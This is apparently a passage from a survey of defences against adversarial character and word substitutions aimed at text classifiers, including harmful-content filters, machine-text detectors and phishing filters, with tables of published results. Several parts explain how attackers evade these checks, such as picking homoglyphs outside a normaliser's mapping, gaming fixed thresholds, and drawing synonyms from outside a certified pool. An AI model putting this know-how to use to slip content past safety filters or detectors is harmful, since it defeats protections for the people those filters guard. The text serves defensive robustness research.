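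Le and colleagues found that other defences worked better against ANTHRO. Adversarial training on misspellings from a separate collection of online comments cut ANTHRO's success rate against BERT from 71–82% to 30–41%. A classifier that reads only a code for each word's sound cut it to 15% or less. But when the attacker could use both ANTHRO's and TextBugger's candidates, success rose to around 70% against adversarial training and above 80% against the sound-based classifier. TextBugger swaps and deletes letters, which often changes how a word sounds.

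### Tests from 2026

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) test a Polish classifier for five kinds of unsafe content, such as hate and crime. Their normaliser converts Cyrillic and Greek homoglyphs, joins spaced-out letters, shortens repeated letters and reverses leetspeak. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged. They applied six attacks to 520 harmful prompts and measured the flip rate, which is the share of the classifier's yes-or-no predictions that differ from those on the original text.

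| Attack | Flip rate, no normaliser | Flip rate, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 5.5% | 0% |
| Leetspeak | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Polish accents removed | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several changes combined | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

A flip rate of exactly zero means that none of the classifier's 2,600 predictions changed, across all five categories and every prompt. An attacker could still get a different result by using homoglyphs outside the normaliser's mapping. Górski and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the normaliser that reverses them, and they call the test a partly closed loop. They had also used homoglyphs, leetspeak and missing accents in training, which may explain why homoglyphs did so little damage even without the normaliser.

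In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether to normalise the training data as well. They built a detector of machine-written English text and tested it on RAID, a public benchmark that includes 12 kinds of attack and keeps its answers hidden. Their normaliser replaces known homoglyphs, applies NFKD, deletes combining accents and invisible characters, and tidies spaces.

The RAID training data contains several altered copies of each text. Normalisation made the copies with homoglyphs, zero-width spaces or extra spaces identical to the original. The usual deduplication step then deleted these copies, so the detector was not trained on those attacks. In a sample of 1,892 texts, only 1,223 distinct ones remained, a loss of 35.4%.

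The table shows how many machine-written texts each version caught when the threshold allowed 1% of human-written texts to be flagged by mistake.

| Training text | Text to be checked | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised | raw | 79.5% |
| Raw | raw | 93.8% |
| Normalised | normalised | 94.5% |
| Raw | normalised | 96.6% |

The improvement from normalising the texts to be checked came entirely from two of the 12 attacks, homoglyphs and zero-width spaces. A detector trained on normalised text and given raw text caught 11.1% of texts with homoglyphs and 1.1% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text raised these figures to 85.8% and 73.8%. With normalisation at inference as well, both reached 97.0%, the same as for unattacked text. On two other benchmarks without such characters, this step made practically no difference.

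The evidence for normalising at inference is stronger than the evidence against normalising the training data. To test normalising at inference, the researchers ran each trained model on both raw and normalised text, so chance differences between training runs can't explain the gains of 15 points for one model and 2.8 for the other. Testing the effect of training data requires two separately trained models, so such differences could affect the result. When the texts to be checked were normalised, training on raw data helped by only 2.1 points, while three training runs of a single configuration differed by up to 10.7. Raw training data is still the safer choice because it gives much better protection if the normaliser misses a character.

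### What normalisation damages

Removing accents can merge unrelated words. In Polish, for example, "sąd" means "court" and "sad" means "orchard". Górski and colleagues left accents unchanged when normalising text, but one of their attacks deleted them, as many English normalisers do to every text. The attack therefore directly measured the effect of accent removal, which changed 2.6% of the classifier's predictions. The figure is probably higher for Polish classifiers in general, because this one was trained on text without accents.

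Normalisation can also damage names. If a normaliser applies NFKD and deletes combining accents, "Müller" becomes "Muller", which may be another person's name. The Polish city name "Łódź" becomes "Łodz", because Ł has no decomposition and keeps its stroke. This matches neither the Polish spelling nor the usual English one, "Lodz". The same rule changes the Russian "мой" ("my", with a singular noun) to "мои" ("my", with a plural), since Unicode treats й as и with an accent.

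In mathematics, the form of a character can affect its meaning. NFKC turns "2³ = 8" into "23 = 8". Textbooks often print a vector as a bold 𝐱 and one of its components as an italic 𝑥, and NFKC turns both into a plain "x". A mapping that turns Greek α into "a" would also make the two letters indistinguishable in a formula that uses both. These errors matter little in a hate-speech filter, but they would cause a system that answers homework questions to give some wrong answers.

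Mapping look-alike characters only in mixed-script words leaves ordinary Russian intact but fails for Uzbek, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) points out that mixed-script strings are ordinary in Uzbek, although Unicode's security standard treats them as a sign of risk. A defender would need to know the language of each passage, and sometimes of each word, before choosing a mapping.

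Normalisation also destroys evidence. Honest writers rarely put a Cyrillic "о" in "Bitcoin", so the character itself suggests fraud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8% of phishing messages and 0.01% of genuine ones contain a mixed-script word, and that one message in 100 is phishing. The probability that a message with such a word is phishing is

(0.01 × 0.08) / (0.01 × 0.08 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.89

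Normalisation removes unusual characters as a clue, so the filter must judge the message by its wording. The system can easily avoid this loss by counting the unusual characters first and passing the count to the classifier with the normalised text. It can also keep the raw text for later investigation. *Occluded Oculus* (2026), a study of disguising an author's style, similarly argues that cleaning a text removes the attack but also weakens software analysis of its style. It recommends normalising the text while selectively preserving useful cues.

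### What a well-informed attacker has left

An attacker who knows the normaliser's mapping can run it on their own computer to find which replacements survive, without querying the target model. The attack needs only one good surviving replacement per word. If the normaliser cancels each of 20 candidates with an independent probability of 95%, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Coverage of 95% therefore stops an attacker who picks characters at random much more often than one who checks them first.

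Fixed thresholds have the same weakness. Bitton and colleagues' normaliser removes punctuation only from words that contain more than a set number of marks, so anyone who has read the code can keep the count at that number. Lowering the threshold would catch this but would also damage words such as "o'clock" and "mother-in-law".

Ordinary misspellings get past normalisation even when its character mapping is complete, because they contain no unusual characters. They are also harder to reverse safely, because someone who writes "dub" may mean "dumb", "dubbed" or a style of music. Normalisation doesn't affect whole-word substitutions such as "film" for "movie" either, since both words use ordinary characters. In the DeBERTa-ConPara tests, normalisation made almost no difference to the ten attacks other than homoglyphs and zero-width spaces, and one of those ten was paraphrasing.

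### Reading the text as a picture

A defender can avoid lists of characters by drawing the text as an image and reading it with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns scanned pages into text. A Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" produce the same pixels in most fonts. Zero-width characters leave no pixels, and text with reversing controls appears in the order a person would see it.

OCR systems can also be attacked. *When Vision Fails* (2023) studies attacks on systems that read rendered text. Attackers can clutter the image with combining accent marks. The paper describes deleting these marks before rendering as reasonable, but this again harms text in languages that use accents. Training the model to read cluttered text instead can go too far, because it may learn to recognise characters that people can't make out.

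Rendering also requires the developer to choose a font, a font size and a canvas, and to publish these with the model, because a different font gives different pixels. A long text doesn't fit on one canvas, and shrinking it makes the letters too small. Splitting it across canvases can cut a word in two, and the model then lacks the neighbouring letters that help it read.

*Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) shows that tiny changes to an image can make OCR output a different word, and that this error can drastically change the result of a language model that reads the output. The attack requires changing individual pixels. Someone who can submit only characters has much less control over the image, so the risk mainly concerns systems that accept scans and screenshots.

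OCR can't distinguish letters from different alphabets if their shapes are identical. The defence relies on this in English, but the same limitation causes errors in Uzbek. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* is about repairing the homoglyphs in OCR output, and its test set contains 359 of them. A defence against homoglyphs in English can therefore introduce them in another language, where a dictionary check often misses them.

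### Learned restoration and real phishing text

Most tests of these defences use disguises that researchers invented, but Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) included real ones in *BitAbuse*. They collected 262,258 emails that people had reported to a website about Bitcoin fraud between 2017 and 2022. After removing non-English text, they had 325,580 sentences, of which 26,591 contained characters the senders had altered. They restored these sentences by hand to get the correct answers, and also artificially altered other sentences from the same emails.

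The researchers compared five ways of restoring the original text. The lookup table replaces each known homoglyph with one letter, and the OCR method reads one character at a time. The spell checker finds the dictionary word with the fewest edits. The researchers trained Character BERT, a version of BERT that processes single characters, on pairs of altered and restored sentences. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, only instructions. The table shows the share of words in the right place after restoration.

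| Method | Real phishing sentences | Artificially altered sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 55.2% | 33.7% |
| OCR | 65.3% | 31.8% |
| Spell checker | 89.1% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7% | 50.3% |
| Character BERT | 99.8% | 95.3% |

The lookup table did badly partly because it lacked many of the characters. Even a longer table couldn't handle characters that stand for different letters in different words, as "1" does in leetspeak. Character BERT uses the surrounding letters to predict which letter is meant. The OCR method had particular trouble with accents, and it had no context because it read characters one at a time. OCR that reads whole lines might do better.

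Every method did better on the real sentences than on the artificial ones. The senders of phishing emails mostly altered vowels, perhaps because too many changes would make a victim suspicious. Testing only on artificial sentences can therefore make a defence look worse than it would be in practice, at least against phishing.

Character BERT had an advantage because it trained on 60% of the dataset it was tested on. When trained on 1%, it still restored 97.0% of words in the real sentences but only 53.2% in the artificial ones. The real emails apparently use a small range of characters and probably repeat much of their wording, so a few hundred examples were enough. The model needed far more data to handle a wider range of characters. A fraudster who switched to new characters, or wrote about something other than Bitcoin, might cause more errors than one would expect from the 99.8% result.

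The result for GPT-4o mini understates its accuracy because the measure counts a word as wrong if it is in the wrong position. One extra or missing word can therefore make the rest of a sentence count as wrong. On a measure that ignores word order, GPT-4o mini came second to Character BERT on both kinds of sentence. However, it refused to process about 13% of the texts in the full dataset because of their content, which is a serious drawback in a filter for harmful messages. Larger and newer models may do better, since the leading chatbots of 2026 can identify many homoglyphs without special training.

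Learned restoration makes errors that a lookup table would not. Character BERT turned one disguised "bitcoin" into "rktcoin" and one "good" into "goog". GPT-4o mini restored "tracking your internet activities" as "taking about internet activities", an error that is hard to notice because every word is an ordinary one. Codes and names are especially at risk because they contain few clues to the right spelling. In the Uzbek study, the language model Qwen2.5 tended to change strings that were already correct, such as "KMK 2.01.03-19" and "LMS.TUIT.UZ". A developer can reduce this damage by restoring only words that contain an unusual character, but the restorer then no longer repairs ordinary misspellings.

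## Can nearby words be normalised as characters can?

A character normaliser cancels a replacement by giving the altered text and the original the same form. A defender can try the same with words. If the target turns both "film" and "movie" into "movie" before passing the text to the model, an attacker gains nothing by swapping them. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) proposes such a normaliser, the Synonym Encoding Method. It gives all the words in a cluster of synonyms the same code and trains the model on the encoded text.

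The method uses counter-fitted GloVe vectors to find at most ten synonyms for each word, all less than 0.5 away. It works through the vocabulary from the most common word to the rarest, skipping any word that already has a code. It gives each remaining word the code of its closest encoded neighbour, or makes the word its own code if no neighbour has one. It then assigns the same code to all the word's neighbours that still lack one.

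Here is a five-word vocabulary with invented distances:

| Word, most common first | Neighbours within 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| movie | film (0.20) | becomes the code "movie" and passes it to "film" |
| film | movie (0.20), picture (0.40) | skipped |
| picture | photo (0.30), film (0.40), painting (0.45) | takes "movie" from "film" and passes it to "photo" and "painting" |
| photo | picture (0.30) | skipped |
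| painting | picture (0.45) | skipped |

All five words now have the code "movie", so "the painting in the film" reaches the model as "the movie in the movie". "Picture" connects "painting" to "film" and "movie", although "painting" is not a neighbour of either.

The protection depends on the order in which words are given codes. If "painting" were the most common word, "picture" would get the same code as "painting", while "movie" and "film" would form a separate cluster. "Film" and "picture" would then have different codes even though they are neighbours, so an attacker could still replace "film" with "picture". In tests on film reviews, Wang and colleagues found that a random order gave much weaker protection than ordering by frequency.

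The table shows accuracy on IMDB film reviews without the encoding, then with it. PWWS is the WordNet attack described earlier, but here it uses counter-fitted neighbours as candidates. The genetic attack is from Alzantot and colleagues.

| Model | No attack | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 88.7%, 86.8% | 4.4%, 71.1% | 7.1%, 71.8% |
| LSTM | 87.3%, 86.8% | 2.2%, 77.3% | 2.6%, 77.0% |
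| BERT | 92.3%, 89.5% | 40.7%, 89.3% | 40.7%, 89.3% |

With the encoding, BERT scored 2.8 points lower on ordinary reviews, but almost every attack failed. However, the attacks drew their candidates from the same counter-fitted vectors that the encoder used, so many replacements had the same code as the original word. The sample size is also unclear, because the paper describes attacking 200 texts per dataset but reports a figure of 89.3%, which is not a whole number of texts out of 200.

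### Chains of neighbours and words with several senses

Merging nearby words loses more information than merging look-alike characters because honest writers use the differences between words. A reviewer who writes "decent" instead of "excellent" is giving weaker praise, while someone writing in English has no reason to choose between a Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а".

Nearness also isn't transitive. "Picture" can be near both "film" and "painting" without those two being near each other. An encoder that gives every pair of neighbours the same code must therefore give all three words the same code. If it gives "film" and "painting" different codes, the code for "picture" must differ from at least one of them, and an attacker can swap that pair to change the encoded text.

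Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, measured how large the classes become when an encoder gives the same code to all words linked by a chain of neighbours. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and up to eight counter-fitted neighbours per word, one class would have contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Of the remaining words, 79% had no neighbours. The Synonym Encoding Method breaks many chains by skipping words that already have a code, but this leaves some neighbours with different codes.

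Words with several senses cause another problem. Chiang and Lee list both "defines" and "games" as neighbours of "sets". An encoder that works on spellings has to give "sets" the same code in "the committee sets a date" and "two chess sets", so either word would be wrong as the code in one of these phrases. A defender could use a different code for each sense, but would first need software that identifies senses reliably, even in texts that an attacker has altered.

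Wang and colleagues tested whether losing distinctions between words matters by replacing 10% of the words in news items with arbitrary dictionary words. The accuracy of a convolutional network fell by only 2.4%. This suggests that a classifier can recognise the topic of a news item from a few words. It can therefore tolerate a coarse encoding, although a translation system needs much more detail.

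*Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) criticises fixed codes as too restrictive and instead replaces words with random synonyms, so that the model trains on many versions of a text. Other defences also keep the words distinct and train the model to give the same answer whichever word from the pool is used.

### Training against the worst replacements

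Randomly chosen synonyms rarely form the most harmful combination. Adversarial training searches for harmful combinations, but querying the model for every candidate is too slow to repeat throughout training. Wang and colleagues therefore use their fast gradient projection attack, which ranks candidates by gradient. It makes the most promising swap anywhere in the text, then recomputes the gradient and repeats, changing up to a quarter of the words.

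The attack is fast enough to target the model as it currently stands at each stage of training. Examples made only once, at the start, would target weaknesses that the model may since have lost. The defence minimises

α·J(x) + (1 − α)·J(x′) + λ·‖F(x) − F(x′)‖

where J is the model's loss, x is the original text, x′ is the altered one and F gives the model's scores for all the labels. The first two terms reward correct answers on both texts. The third penalises any difference in the scores, even if both answers are correct. Wang and colleagues set α and λ to 0.5. If the losses are 0.1 and 1.5 and the scores are 2.0 apart, the total is 0.05 + 0.75 + 1.0 = 1.8, so more than half of it comes from the difference in scores.

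The next table compares this defence with synonym encoding and with training on interval bounds, which is explained below. Each cell gives accuracy on the full test set without an attack, then accuracy on 200 texts after an attack by an improved genetic search.

| Texts and model | No defence | Synonym encoding | Interval bounds | Fast gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, convolutional | 92.3%, 30.0% | 89.7%, 80.0% | 89.4%, 86.0% | 91.8%, 88.0% |
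| News, LSTM | 92.6%, 26.5% | 90.9%, 85.5% | 86.3%, 79.5% | 92.0%, 88.0% |
| Yahoo, convolutional | 72.3%, 3.5% | 70.0%, 59.0% | 64.2%, 61.0% | 71.0%, 62.5% |
| Yahoo, LSTM | 75.1%, 5.5% | 72.8%, 62.5% | 51.2%, 31.5% | 74.2%, 67.5% |

Fast gradient training did best in all four rows and lowered accuracy on unattacked text by at most 1.3 points. Without the penalty on differing scores, the convolutional network's after-attack accuracy on news was 75.0% instead of 88.0%. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training from image recognition, reached only 29.0%, no better than ordinary training.

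These figures show how well the model resisted particular searches. A better search might find combinations that neither the training nor the tests included.

### A guarantee for every combination

With the pools that Jia and colleagues use, the median IMDB review has about 10³¹ possible combinations, too many to test. They instead use interval bound propagation to calculate limits on how far any combination can change the model's output. If the model's answer is correct even at the worst limit, it is correct for every text the pools allow.

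The calculation starts with a box around the vectors of all the words in one pool, including the original word. For word i and coordinate j, the sides of the box are

ℓ_ij = min φ(w)_j and u_ij = max φ(w)_j, over all w in S(x, i)

where S(x, i) is the pool for word i of text x, and φ(w)_j is the j-th number in the vector of word w. Suppose vectors have only two numbers, a and b, and a one-word review is positive if 2a − b is above 0.5. The values are invented:

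| Point | a | b | 2a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| good (original) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| great | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| decent | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Worst corner of the box | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The box runs from 0.5 to 0.9 for a and from 0.1 to 0.4 for b. Its worst corner scores 0.6, so the model will call the review positive whichever word the attacker picks. The bound is loose because no word lies at that corner. If the cut-off were 0.7, the calculation could not certify the review, although all three words would still pass.

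In a real model, each layer turns the intervals it receives into intervals for the next layer. Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper limit on the loss, which teaches the model to keep the limits tight. The model also learns to adjust the word vectors so the words in a pool fit into a smaller box. Without this adjustment, Jia and colleagues could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews.

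Certified accuracy is the share of texts for which the calculation proves that the model is correct on every allowed combination. On IMDB reviews, the best model had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an accuracy of 75.0% under the genetic attack, so its true accuracy against the strongest possible attack from those pools lies between the two. On textual entailment, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%. An ordinary convolutional network on IMDB had a certified accuracy of 0.1% and an accuracy of 7.9% under attack. Adding randomly altered reviews to its training data raised these to only 0.3% and 35.2%.

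The guarantee reduced accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 89% to 81%, and training took two to four times as long. But computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, compared with over three hours to run the genetic attack on them.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies interval bound propagation to both character and synonym substitutions. The technique is harder to use on larger models because looseness in one layer's intervals carries over into the next. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the intervals grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use on BERT.

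### When the attacker draws from another pool

The guarantee covers only the words in the defender's pool ("good", "great" and "decent") and any other word whose vector happens to lie inside the box. Suppose the attacker replaces "good" with "solid", which isn't in the pool and whose vector, (0.4, 0.5), lies outside the box. The score is then 0.3 and the classifier labels the review negative, even though the certificate was correct for the words it covered.

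In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested defences when the attacker's and defender's pools differ. The attackers took candidates from counter-fitted vectors, while the defenders used either the same pools or pools from ordinary GloVe vectors. The three defences, all for BERT, were SAFER, DNE and ASCC. SAFER makes many copies of a text, replaces words in them with random synonyms, and combines the model's answers. DNE and ASCC train the model on points in the region between a word's vector and those of its synonyms. The table gives after-attack accuracy on news items.

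| Defence | TextFooler, same pool | TextFooler, different pool | TextBugger, same pool | TextBugger, different pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 42.2% | 28.2% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 44.2% | 37.0% |

Undefended BERT scored 19.1% under TextFooler and 23.5% under TextBugger. Relative to these baselines, each defence lost more than half of its benefit against TextFooler when the pools differed, and DNE lost three quarters of its benefit against TextBugger.

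Part of this loss may come from flaws in the defenders' pools. Ordinary GloVe puts antonyms close together, so a defender who uses it trains the model on some replacements that reverse the meaning. But the two sets of pools overlapped considerably, and an attacker with a less similar source might do more damage. The study did not test synonym encoding or interval bounds, but both also depend on a pool chosen in advance.

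FreeLB++, a defence that uses no word list, kept 51.5% accuracy under TextFooler, more than SAFER did even with the attacker's own pool. It is a version of FreeLB that allows larger shifts of the word vectors during training. However, FreeLB++ offers no guarantee, and under BERT-Attack its accuracy was 41.8%, slightly below DNE's 42.4%.

### Guarantees from random copies

RanMASK, another defence in the same comparison, gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on a pool. It makes many copies of a text, hides most of the words in each at random, and lets the model vote. If a text has n words, each copy keeps s of them and the attacker changes d, the probability that a copy shows at least one changed word is

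Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. A copy that hides all the changed words is the same as it would have been without the attack, so the attack can shift the share of votes by at most Δ. With two possible labels, the answer is safe if the correct label's share p satisfies p − Δ > 0.5.

For a text of 40 words with four visible in each copy, Δ is 0.10 for one changed word and 0.28 for three. A label with 80% of the votes is therefore safe against any three replacements, whatever the new words are. For seven changed words, Δ is 0.55, so even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee. Hiding more words extends the guarantee to more changed words but makes each copy harder to classify. With 90% of the words hidden, accuracy on unattacked news fell from 94.5% to 91.7%.

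Replacing words with random synonyms keeps the text more readable, but chains of synonyms can again link unrelated words. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* criticises SAFER for linking many unrelated words this way, and reports that SAFER gained some robustness but its accuracy on unattacked text fell from 96% to 82%.

Voting can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In the tests by Li and colleagues, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when it averaged the model's scores and 78.6% when it counted votes. The votes were often nearly unanimous, so a single replacement rarely changed the result and the attacker couldn't tell which candidates were helping. A label-only attack, which doesn't need that information, might do better.

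Voting suits large language models better than interval bounds do because it needs no access to a model's internals. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses random copies for this reason. Other recent work includes *AdaptDel* (2025), which deletes words at an adaptable rate, and *S-GBT* (2026), which again addresses certified robustness against word substitution.

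In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) report certificates for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model several generations older than the leading systems of 2026. A language model first shortens the input to its most informative words. The method then makes 1,000 copies, replacing words with random synonyms mainly from WordNet, and discards copies outside the largest cluster of similar meanings. GPT-3.5 classifies the remaining copies, and a majority vote decides the final label.

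The average number of replacements covered was 1.58 for short film reviews, 3.51 for news and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. RanMASK's averages on the same shortened inputs were 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. In separate tests on Vicuna, a small open model, TextBugger still succeeded on 41.3% of the film reviews and 29.8% of the news items.

The certificates are weaker than they look. They count changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text. A single edit to the full text could change which words the language model keeps. The proof also requires two copies to be identical whenever they hide all the changed words. *CluCERT* fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word, so if the attacker has changed "good" to "solid", the gap may receive a synonym of "solid" rather than of "good". The two copies then differ, and the proof no longer applies.
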